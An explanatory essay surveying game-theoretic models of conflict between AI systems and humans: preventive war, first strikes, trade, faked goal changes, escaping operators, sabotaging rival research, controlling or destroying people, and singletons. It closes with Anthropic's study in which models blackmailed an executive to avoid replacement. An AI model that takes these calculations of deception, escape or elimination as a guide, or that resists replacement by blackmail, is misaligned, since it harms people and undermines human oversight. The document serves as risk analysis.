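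If four years matter, fighting at once is worth 150 units to humans. The AI could give them all 100 units in the first year, but it would leave them at most 40 over the next three, because by then it could expect to win 260 of the remaining 300 in a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 140 units to humans, so they attack.

Both sides would prefer a different arrangement, in which the AI gave humans 40 units every year. Humans would receive 160 units in total and the AI would keep 240, whereas war in the first year is worth only 150 to humans and 230 to the AI. But after the first year, the AI could expect 180 more units by keeping its promise and 260 by fighting. It would break the promise, so humans have no reason to accept the arrangement.

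People in this example attack because they expect a bad settlement later, when they will be too weak to refuse it, and not because they expect the AI to attack them. Fearon argues that preventive war results from an inability to make binding promises, and that a shift in power does not make war rational by itself.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts with AI. Systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly help improve themselves. He considers sudden gains especially dangerous because gradual ones leave more time to bargain. He therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

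Some deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein compares the off switch to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next war. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who gave one up. The same is true of any agreement about whether an AI may improve itself. A side payment can compensate the party that gives way, but only if that party trusts that the payments will continue after it has lost its leverage.

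### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. In many games, players learn to cooperate because they will meet again and can punish a betrayal, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot punish anyone.

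The same thing can happen in the first example. Suppose the AI has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first, but only 45 per cent if humans do. Striking first is then worth 65 units to the AI and 45 to humans. No division of 100 units gives both sides that much, so under any agreement at least one side has a reason to attack.

Peace becomes impossible in this way when striking first changes the odds by more than the combined costs of war. Here the difference is 30 percentage points, and the costs are 20 per cent of the total. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case. European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking first in 1914, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. A boxed AI and its operators could come closer to this extreme. The operators might win outright by using the switch before the AI acted, and the AI might win by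 escaping before they noticed.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause, after information failures and power shifts, concerns how far a war goes more than how it starts. He imagines that each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is therefore a side's best choice only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too.

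Human enemies can sometimes coordinate using focal points, which are obvious stopping places that both sides recognise without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling's examples include coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein argues that such limits usually need some symmetry. An army may spare enemy cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests creating some symmetry deliberately, perhaps by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica.

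Fearon doubts that two states would fail at a game like this if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk to each other. An AI and its operators can also talk, so a lack of focal points would matter most when neither side believed the other. That is more likely if they already have reasons to deceive each other.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a legal way to make peace more attractive (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The law lets the owner do this and would help enforce the decision. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and to regard everyone who might help the owner as an enemy.

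They model the conflict with these payoffs. To "attack" means to try to disempower the other side permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

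Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to solve.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off or change its goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving it a legal right not to be switched off would not reliably work either. Such a right would benefit the AI at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable.

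Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. Smaller contracts would be enforceable. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and both would gain. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from billions of such deals over many years would make peace worth more than victory. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

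Suppose trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff in the table, but only while both keep the peace. Mutual peace is then worth 6,000 to each, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful partner. Likewise, neither of Fearon's gunslingers would want to shoot the other in the back if he earned more by trading with him.

But trade does not remove the danger entirely. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. With these figures, each side should keep the peace only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will. If trade were worth 10,000 to each, 11 per cent confidence would be enough.

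The proposal also relies on courts that can enforce their judgments. An AI that grew rich through trade might become strong enough to ignore the courts, which would be another shift in power. Salib and Goldstein consider the risk that AIs would use their rights to gain power, and argue that wherever the rights made any difference, the expected effect would be good. They limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would take a real risk by trying.

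### What an all-powerful AI might leave people

Goldstein sets a similar limit on his own analysis, since an AI vastly stronger than humanity would have no more need to bargain with people than a person stepping on an anthill has to bargain with the ants. Under Fearon's formula, some deals would still be possible, but they would leave people almost nothing. If the AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and lost only 0.1 units by fighting, it would accept no less than 99.8 of the 100 units.

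Economists have studied rulers with nearly that much power over their subjects, and some of those rulers had reasons for restraint. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revision of the 2025 paper, Thompson (2026) applies this work to the machine that buys zinc only because people would punish theft, then removes people's defences from the example one at a time.

The machine becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The machine may therefore limit how much zinc it takes so that people prefer to stay.

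Next, Thompson removes the rivals, so that people have nowhere to go. The machine can now either seize everything or take a regular share and leave people with enough zinc to make it worth their while to produce more. Thompson calls the second policy taxation, although people get nothing in return. Let *S* be what the machine gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have lost their reason to produce, and *T* the yearly tax. The machine values each year's income δ times as much as the previous year's, where δ is between 0 and 1. Taxing people forever is worth

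$$\frac{T}{1-\delta}$$

and taking everything is worth

$$S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

The machine does at least as well by taxing if

$$\delta \geq \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

For example, suppose the machine could seize 100 tonnes of zinc now and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, or collect a tax of 30 tonnes every year. It should choose the tax if δ is at least 0.78. With δ at 0.99, taxation is worth 3,000 tonnes and seizure only 1,090. With δ at 0.5, taxation is worth 60 tonnes and seizure 110.

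In Saklakov's model, patience gives an AI more reason to attack its operators, but in Thompson's, it gives an AI that has already won more reason to keep its subjects productive. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future could backfire. Such an AI would be less likely to seek power, but would do more damage if it gained power.

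In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People produce only enough for themselves, because the AI could steal any surplus. If the AI wants them to produce more, it has to pay in advance. Let *E* be the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, and *I* the value of ignoring people and getting its materials elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if it values a delivery in the next period at least *I*/*E* times as much as the same delivery now. If *E* is 25 and *I* is 20, it must value the later delivery at least 0.8 times as much. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

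An AI strong enough to take everything could presumably also force people to work. Thompson argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. But that argument applies only to an owner with a long-term interest in its slaves, and an AI with only one chance to take anything has no such interest.

People survive in all of these outcomes, though none is friendly in the ordinary sense. Thompson concludes that the worst happens only if people cannot punish the AI and have nowhere to go, and the AI is too impatient.

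### Whether human work stays worth having

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set the condition that, for trade to happen, the AI must gain more from dealing with people than from taking their resources. That condition matters here as much as patience. In Thompson's model, *s* includes only what the AI can take from people it has already ruined. If it removed them altogether, it could put its own machines on their land and use their energy and materials.

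Suppose those machines would make 40 tonnes of zinc a year, while taxing people would bring in 30. The AI then gets more by taking everything in the first year and in every later year, so it does better that way however patient it is. With δ at 0.99, replacing people is worth 4,060 tonnes to the AI and taxing them is worth 3,000. A patient AI therefore has more to gain from getting rid of people in this case than an impatient one.

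Thompson defends the value of human work with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 engineering designs or 50 kilograms of zinc, while a person can produce one kilogram of zinc and no useful designs. The AI gives up two designs for every kilogram of zinc it makes, so it would gain by trading people one design per kilogram instead, even though it makes zinc 50 times faster than they do. Salib and Goldstein use the same principle to argue that humans could have something to trade for much longer than many people expect.

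The principle shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not that the stronger party should let the weaker one keep what it has to trade. If the land and energy that support one person could run a machine that makes five kilograms of zinc an hour, the AI would do better with the machine. It might leave the person alone if building the machine took a lot of resources or if it had more land than it could use, but its reason would then be the resources needed to replace people.

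Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But such an AI may not want anything they can offer.

### Rewriting goals to make a promise believable

Promises fail in these models because an AI that made one in good faith would later have a reason to break it. Because an AI is software, it might be able to remove that reason by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains when this would be rational.

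In their example, an AI promises a woman called Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. Suppose the AI values good treatment at 10 and bad treatment at 2, and loses 3 by giving the reward. If it rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5, it will keep its promise, and Alice can rely on that. Even by its old goals, it then ends up with 7 instead of 2.

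Miller and colleagues argue that an AI will normally change its goals only if three things are true:

1. It expects to do better by its old goals if it makes the change.
2. It cares how others will treat it.
3. Others can see at least part of what its goals are.

An AI that could rewrite itself could solve the four-year problem by making itself want humans to have their 40 units a year. It would then receive 240 units, compared with 230 from a war in the first year.

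But the AI would gain more from a convincing fake than from a real change. If it got away with pretending, it would keep 60 units in the first year, attack in the second with a 90 per cent chance of winning, and expect 320 units in total. If people caught it, war would start at once, and the AI would expect 230. It would therefore do better to pretend unless people could detect at least 89 per cent of fakes.

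A real change of goals might not be permanent either. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could hide a program that would later restore its old goals. With its new goals, the AI would not want the old ones restored, so it would spend resources searching for the program. People would also have to worry about the program, which makes the AI's promise less valuable to them.

An AI could also use the same ability to drive a harder bargain. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents dividing $100. If one has made itself unable to tolerate less than $80, the other will probably give way, but if both have done this, neither gets anything. In this section's first example, humans would rather fight than let the AI have more than 70 units, so an AI that had committed itself to demanding 80 would cause a war.

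This applies to an AI that still needs other people's trust. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its original goals, because it would have no reason to care how others treated it.

### Decision theory and people with nothing to offer

Some people hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity anyway because it would use a more sophisticated decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the standard advice is to betray the other player. But if two AIs run the same program, each can work out that the other will make the same choice. With the payoffs in the table above, they either both hold back and get 3,000 each or both attack and get 1,000 each. Under some newer theories, such as functional decision theory, an agent takes this connection into account, so the two AIs both hold back.

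Rational parties cooperate because each gets more by doing so. By the same theory, an AI should attack a partner who will hold back no matter what the AI does, since it then gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. A superintelligence that already had full control would be in that position with humanity, because sparing people would not change anything they could do for it.

A boxed AI needs its operators to release it, so they might try to make a deal first. Suppose they agree to release it if it will later give humanity half of everything it gains. Once released, it could keep everything. An AI using one of the newer decision theories might still hand over half if the operators had predicted its behaviour accurately and would have kept it confined had they foreseen a betrayal.

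An honest AI keeps half of what it gains and a dishonest one keeps all of it. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if the operators can predict honesty well enough to be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. A dishonest AI has a strong incentive to look honest, perhaps by hiding its plans in a part of its program that nobody understands. Operators who could detect this deception would probably know enough about artificial minds to build one with friendly goals, and would not need the deal.

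## Why removing future rivals could end in a single power

An AI that has taken the off switch away from its operators still shares the world with people who know how to build AIs, and they might build a rival. According to the fifth premise of the hostile argument, the AI has the same reason to deal with that future threat as with the threat of being switched off.

Fearon argues that states fight preventive wars because a rising power cannot make a binding promise. The problem is worse with a rival that doesn't exist yet, because it cannot promise anything. Its future builders can, but an AI that reached an agreement with every laboratory this year would have no agreement with a laboratory that opened next year. Deals are therefore harder to use against future rivals than in a dispute over the off switch, unless they include a way to check who is building what.

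### Disabling, controlling or destroying

An AI could remove the threat people pose to it in several ways, some much worse for them than others. It could disable their means of harming it, for instance by copying itself to computers they cannot reach. It could control them, leaving them alive and at work while it policed the supply of computer chips, or it could destroy them.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes a mild version in which a few capable AIs stop people from building better ones. They corrupt the researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware and produce false results that lead to dead ends. Salib suggests two motives, neither of which requires killing anyone. A more powerful AI with different goals would endanger the existing AIs as well as people, and people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

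Bengio and colleagues state the elimination step cautiously in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, saying only that putting itself beyond human control "may be rational" for a self-preserving AI, with killing everyone as the extreme case. The threat they consider there is shutdown, and they don't mention that people might build a rival, so the passage supports the third premise better than the fifth. They also point out that an AI without good robots would still need human labour, and human industry for its electricity and hardware. Killing people would cut off those supplies, so such an AI would have to work through them, perhaps by influencing leaders, paying for help or hacking infrastructure.

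The hostile argument supports destruction only if destruction gives the AI more expected reward than any other option. A calculation with invented figures shows when that is true. As in Saklakov's model, the AI earns 1 unit of reward per step and values each step's reward γ times as much as the previous one's. It has already disabled the off switch, and the remaining danger is that people will build a rival that permanently ends its rewards.

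| Policy | Chance of a fatal rival per step | Cost to the AI | Value if γ is 0.99 | Value if γ is 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 1% | None | 50 | 91 |
| Control people | 0.01% | 5% of every step's reward | 94 | 864 |
| Destroy people | 0% | 10 units, once | 90 | 990 |

The less patient AI does best to control people, and would prefer to destroy them only if policing took more than about 9 per cent of its reward. The more patient AI does best to destroy them even if policing took none of its reward, because over a long future a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step matters more than a single loss of 10 units. But the table leaves out any value from human work. If that work raised the patient AI's reward by more than about 14 per cent, control would be its best option. The 10-unit loss also leaves out the chance that the attack fails.

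### How large a lead has to be

An AI could not police or destroy all of humanity without an enormous lead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other assets large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gets such a lead depends largely on how fast an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important, such as the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the follower trailed the leader by between one month and five years. If the AI's rise took days, a rival would almost certainly be too far behind to matter, but if it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

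In between, the timing within the rise matters. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind starts its own rise when the leader is halfway through, but the leader still becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

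He also gives a simple model, in which the AI's capability *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose people contribute a constant effort *c*, the AI contributes effort equal to its own capability, and the difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c + I}{1/I} = (c+I)\,I$$

Bostrom sets *c* so that human effort alone doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. After the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

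Under the same equations, if a rival is three months behind and learns nothing from the leader, the leader is about 12 per cent ahead when it reaches the crossover. When the leader has grown to a thousand times the crossover level, the rival is at only about eight times that level, so the leader is more than 120 times as capable.

This result depends on improvement getting easier as the AI gets better. If the difficulty stayed constant and the AI did all the work, growth would be exponential, and a three-month lag would always mean the same ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's. That ratio could still be huge (about 8,000 if capability doubled every week), but it would not grow. If improvement got harder, the rival could catch up. Bostrom offers his curve only as an illustration and says the real difficulty is not yet well understood.

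In a reply to KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about this chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could give one party a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to get away with taking the world's.

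### Why a state might hold back when an AI would not

States that could dominate others do not always try to. Bostrom lists several reasons for this and asks whether each would restrain an AI.

He starts with risk. People rarely stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and states do not risk all their territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, but people refuse them because each extra unit of wealth or land matters less to them than the one before, and this need not be true of an AI.

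People also have moral limits. Some refuse to do certain things however good the result would be. Others stop looking once they find a good enough option, or do what they think their role requires. An AI that maximises expected utility does none of this unless its goals include it.

Uncertainty holds people back too. Revolutions often overthrow a government and then fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Someone considering an irreversible, unprecedented act has good reason to hesitate. A superintelligence might predict the outcome better and so hesitate less.

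Internal disagreement may deter a group of people from seizing power, but not a single unified AI, which has no factions. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 people who could seize power. A majority of 60 could then shut out the other 40, 35 of the 60 could shut out the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could shut out the remaining 15. Each of the original 100 may therefore prefer to keep the existing rules.

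The last reason is that taking over the world could do much less harm. Conquest by nuclear war would have been appalling for the winner too, but a country with a large enough technological lead might disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. Bostrom doubts there would be a convincing moral objection to using such a lead to set up a fair and representative world government.

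Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence would be more likely than today's states to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton. His reasons support this, but they show only that an AI *could* lack human restraints. Forethought proposes training AIs to have one of those restraints, risk aversion. An AI with better foresight might also see that taking over was a bad idea. And if a company or an army commanded the AI, the people in charge would have the same trouble with factions as Bostrom's 100 conspirators, as he acknowledges in a note.

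### The American atomic monopoly

Bostrom's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. He thinks that during those years and for some time afterwards, it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used its monopoly to bargain for a strong international government with exclusive control of nuclear weapons.

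The United States proposed a version of the second course in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have taken charge of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto on nuclear matters, so none of them could have blocked its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

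Some prominent intellectuals favoured force or the threat of it. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long opposed war, seems to have wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear war if it would not accept the Baruch Plan. He later campaigned for both sides to disarm. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reportedly believed that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and asked why the United States should wait until tomorrow to bomb it. Bostrom cautions that von Neumann may have said this to impress anti-communist officials, and that nobody can know whether he would have ordered an attack.

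Von Neumann's reported reasoning is the fifth premise applied to states. If a rival is certain to become dangerous and will only get stronger, waiting makes the eventual war worse. The assumption that war was inevitable proved false. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and it and the United States went through a long and dangerous arms race without attacking each other directly.

The United States did not strike the Soviet Union, and one participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion doubted that it could have won if it had. The Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. If that is right, the American advantage was not decisive, and the episode does not show how a power with a decisive advantage would act. Another participant replied that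 even a 50 per cent chance of world dominance would not have tempted the United States if the alternative was destruction, but that an AI that was neither risk-averse nor bound by moral rules might have accepted the gamble.

If the advantage *was* decisive, the episode is a counterexample to the idea that whoever can take sole control will do so. But it is a single case, and the human government that held back was subject to every restraint on Bostrom's list. It is weak evidence of how a machine without those restraints would behave.

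### The forecast that one power will eventually rule

The singleton hypothesis is broader than the hostile argument, since the single power could come about peacefully and need not be an AI. In his 2005 note, Bostrom supports it with a long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He also expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make it easier to govern the world from one centre, although wider use of encryption might make it harder. A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could also give one party a lead that it could use to stop others from catching up.

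Public support for a singleton could also grow if problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and suggests that another catastrophe could have a similar effect. Once a singleton existed, it might use surveillance and other security technologies to prevent internal challenges, and so last forever.

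The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons. States now cooperate more, but large empires broke up in the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. The prospect of permanence is a stronger reason, because a world of many powers could end at any time, while a stable singleton would need to form only once. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one power gained permanent control, the chance of still having several powers after 50 years would be about 8 per cent. If the risk started at 5 per cent but halved every year, the chance of several powers lasting indefinitely would be about 90 per cent. So the forecast depends on whether the risk persists or fades as the competing powers learn to guard against it.

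A singleton would not necessarily be bad. Besides ending arms races, it could prevent the extreme inequality that might result if one state or small group gained a decisive advantage and kept the benefits. Bostrom argues that a singleton set up beforehand might share them more fairly. It could also limit harmful competition. In *Superintelligence*, he describes a future economy in which digital workers compete so fiercely that they gradually lose everything unproductive, including play, friendship and perhaps consciousness. Such a society could be technologically advanced but have nobody in it to enjoy the results. A well-designed singleton could restrain that competition, though it could make competition compulsory if it were designed badly.

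### When an AI's own successors are the rivals

To gain a decisive advantage, an AI would probably have to improve itself or build others to help it. But a helper strong enough to defeat humanity might also be able to defeat the AI that built it.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this objection with a model from economics in which the strong simply take whatever the weak have. People differ in strength *s* from 0 to 1, and *f(s)* is the amount of resources that people of strength *s* hold. An AI that wants paperclips can raise its own strength to *y* at a cost of *c(y)*. It chooses the *y* that maximises

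$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly over the range of strengths, and *c(y)* is 40*y*². An AI that goes halfway up the range gains 50 units and uses 10, leaving it with 40. One that becomes stronger than everyone gains 100 and uses 40, leaving it with 60, so the AI takes everything. Gans shows that the same happens whenever each extra bit of strength yields more than it uses.

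He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI has no strength of its own, so a power-seeking specialist would take its resources too and leave it with no paperclips. It would rather make a few paperclips than none, so it never switches that specialist on. It would still use AIs that specialise in research, because they are too weak to take anything from it. Without a power-seeking specialist, people keep what they own, and the paperclip AI has to trade for its materials.

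The paperclip AI might try to avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over everything it wins. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished. If it thought it might need more power later, it would keep accumulating power and use resources the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. But he accepts that his result fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals.

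Salib doubts both of Gans's assumptions and tries to make his argument without them. In his example, people train an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal into the shape of paperclips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the reward but a disaster for the first AI, because it will use all the metal for casting. The first AI cannot prevent this by copying its own goal into the successor, because the goal is scattered across billions of numbers that no one, including the AI itself, knows how to read.

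Even an exact copy of an AI could be its rival. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, its copy's goal is to maximise the metal that the *copy* bends, and they compete for the same metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. Bengio and colleagues instead warn that several copies of one AI, or an AI and its improved versions, might naturally collude against people if they have the same goals. The disagreement depends on whether an AI's goal refers to the AI itself. If the goal is for more metal to be bent, whoever bends it, the copies would be natural allies.

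Bostrom draws on Carl Shulman's idea for keeping a large group of digital minds loyal. Its organisers would prepare one trustworthy mind, save it, and run as many copies as they needed. After a short period of work, they would replace each copy with a fresh one from the saved file, so that no copy had time to change its views. Bostrom points out that this is easier than giving an AI a chosen goal, because the members only have to share *some* goal. This method would make a large police force possible, but it would not make its members more intelligent, so it would not resolve Salib's worry about improved successors.

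Salib concludes that AIs will probably understand the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can do it safely. He therefore expects progress to level off at around human ability for a while, at least if the AIs can influence it.

An AI in a desperate position might still build a stronger successor, because doing so is a gamble much like attacking. Suppose the successor would free a boxed AI if it shared the AI's goal, and leave it with nothing otherwise. The AI then needs the same odds as for an attack that might fail. If the operators have a 1 per cent chance of switching it off at each step, it should build the successor only if it is more than 51 per cent sure that the successor shares its goal. If the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent, it needs to be only 9 per cent sure.

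Salib's argument also strengthens the fifth premise in one respect. An AI that is afraid to build a better AI has more reason to stop people from building one. It may be slower to gain a decisive advantage, but it has a clearer motive to turn any advantage it has against AI research.

### Whether several AIs could keep one another in check

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) argues that if several AIs became powerful at about the same time, there is a real possibility that none could remove the others. A small lead is rarely decisive, and the leader may not know about rivals that are developing in secret. Turning a discovery into power also takes time. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Competitors also only need to block the leader,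 which is usually easier than dominating everyone else.

Wu thinks people would also be safer among several AIs than under one. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, others might intervene because they expected its success to make it stronger than them.

That protection depends on defence being at least roughly as easy as attack, which Bengio and colleagues doubt. They give the example of a hostile AI that secretly prepares and releases a lethal, highly contagious virus. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it could take months or years, and the hostile AI could release other viruses in the meantime. Rival AIs might also cooperate at people's expense, since an AI that objected to another taking everything might still agree to split it.

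Two powers that could each destroy the other have good reason to keep the peace, but only until one finds a way to win safely. Bostrom suggests that this might happen in a second wave of progress. If AIs did research thousands of times faster than people, a lead of a few days could be enough for one power to develop a decisive weapon before the other. Retaliation might not deter it, because a digital power that lost nine-tenths of its population could restore them from backups. But if spying sped up as much as research, the lead would be worth no more than it is today.

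In the dissertation, Wu establishes that domination by one AI is not inevitable, but claims nothing more about how likely a balance of power is. It is harder to say how long a balance would last. The AIs would also have to worry about new competitors, so they might agree to prevent anyone else from building a powerful AI. They would then be removing future rivals jointly, and if their agreement were strong enough to control the whole world, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

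### Threats that nobody can remove

Even an AI without rivals would face some dangers. The Technically Exists blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines an inevitable threat as one that will eventually end an agency whatever the agency does. Likely examples include the heat death of the universe, which will leave no usable energy for computation, and vacuum decay, a possible physical event that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If any such threat applies to every possible agency, no agency can prevent *all* threats to its existence, so strictly speaking none can meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

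Limiting the definition to threats from other agents easily repairs it. The objection is a more serious problem for the idea that an AI would go on removing threats until none were left. An AI that maximises expected utility spends resources on safety only as long as the extra safety is worth more to it than other uses of those resources. If the AI already faced a 1 per cent chance per century of destruction from causes it could not affect, cutting the risk from people from one in a billion to zero would gain it almost nothing, so it would do so only if that took almost no resources.

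### A merger instead of a war

Rivals who fear one another could end the danger without a war by merging into a singleton. Suppose two AIs each have an even chance of winning a war for 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. War then has an expected value of 40 units for each of them. If they instead build a single successor that gives equal weight to both their goals, and then hand everything over to it, each gets the equivalent of 50. The merger also solves the commitment problem, because nobody is left who could break the agreement later.

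Bostrom thinks that even if there were many powers when superintelligence arrived, a treaty might unite them almost immediately. AIs that need only a limited share of resources would have particular reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a fight in which they could lose everything.

The first obstacle is cheating. Lie detectors could help, but Bostrom describes how a leader could beat them by ordering subordinates to break the treaty and hide the evidence, then erasing the memory of having given the order. An independent agency could enforce the treaty, but it would have to be stronger than everyone who had signed, and so would already be a singleton. The parties could design an AI together to serve as this agency, if they knew how to give it the goals they had agreed on.

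Distrust can lead one side to reject even a generous offer. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share a planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. In the example above, each AI should agree to merge only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the successor will honour its half of the bargain. Salib supposes that an AI cannot reliably pass its goals on to its own successor. If so, it will find it just as hard to verify a joint successor.

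The parties also have to agree on how to divide the gains. AIs that bound themselves to incompatible demands would get nothing, like the two agents dividing $100 in the example by Miller and colleagues. Bostrom says moving first could be a huge advantage. The first AI to commit itself, provably and irrevocably, to taking 99 per cent could leave the others to choose between 1 per cent and nothing, unless they had already committed to refusing unfair offers. He hopes the AIs would settle on some shared idea of fairness, but thinks total war or endless conflict is also possible.

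A peaceful merger could still go badly for people. People would get a share if they still had something to bargain with, or if one of the AIs had friendly goals and was strong enough to insist on them. Otherwise, the AIs could divide all 100 units among themselves, including whatever people had owned.

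## What current AI models do when survival or rivalry is at stake

Researchers have put language models into situations that resemble steps in the two arguments, such as facing replacement or competing for food. These models are not perfectly rational. They make mistakes, and a few extra words in a prompt can reverse what they do. Their goals, so far as they have any, come partly from training and partly from their instructions. Experiments can therefore show whether a step occurs in existing systems, and under what conditions, but not what a perfectly rational agent would do.

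### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies in the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. The model learned from the firm's messages that an executive was having an affair and would replace it with another system that afternoon. It could send emails without approval. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the messages implied that every honest way to stop the replacement would fail.

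The researchers varied whether the firm planned to replace the model and whether the model's assigned goal (usually to serve American interests) conflicted with the firm's new direction. To test a goal conflict on its own, they instead gave the model a chance to leak secret designs to a rival firm that shared its goal, which would not help the model survive. They ran each model through each version 100 times. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

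| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
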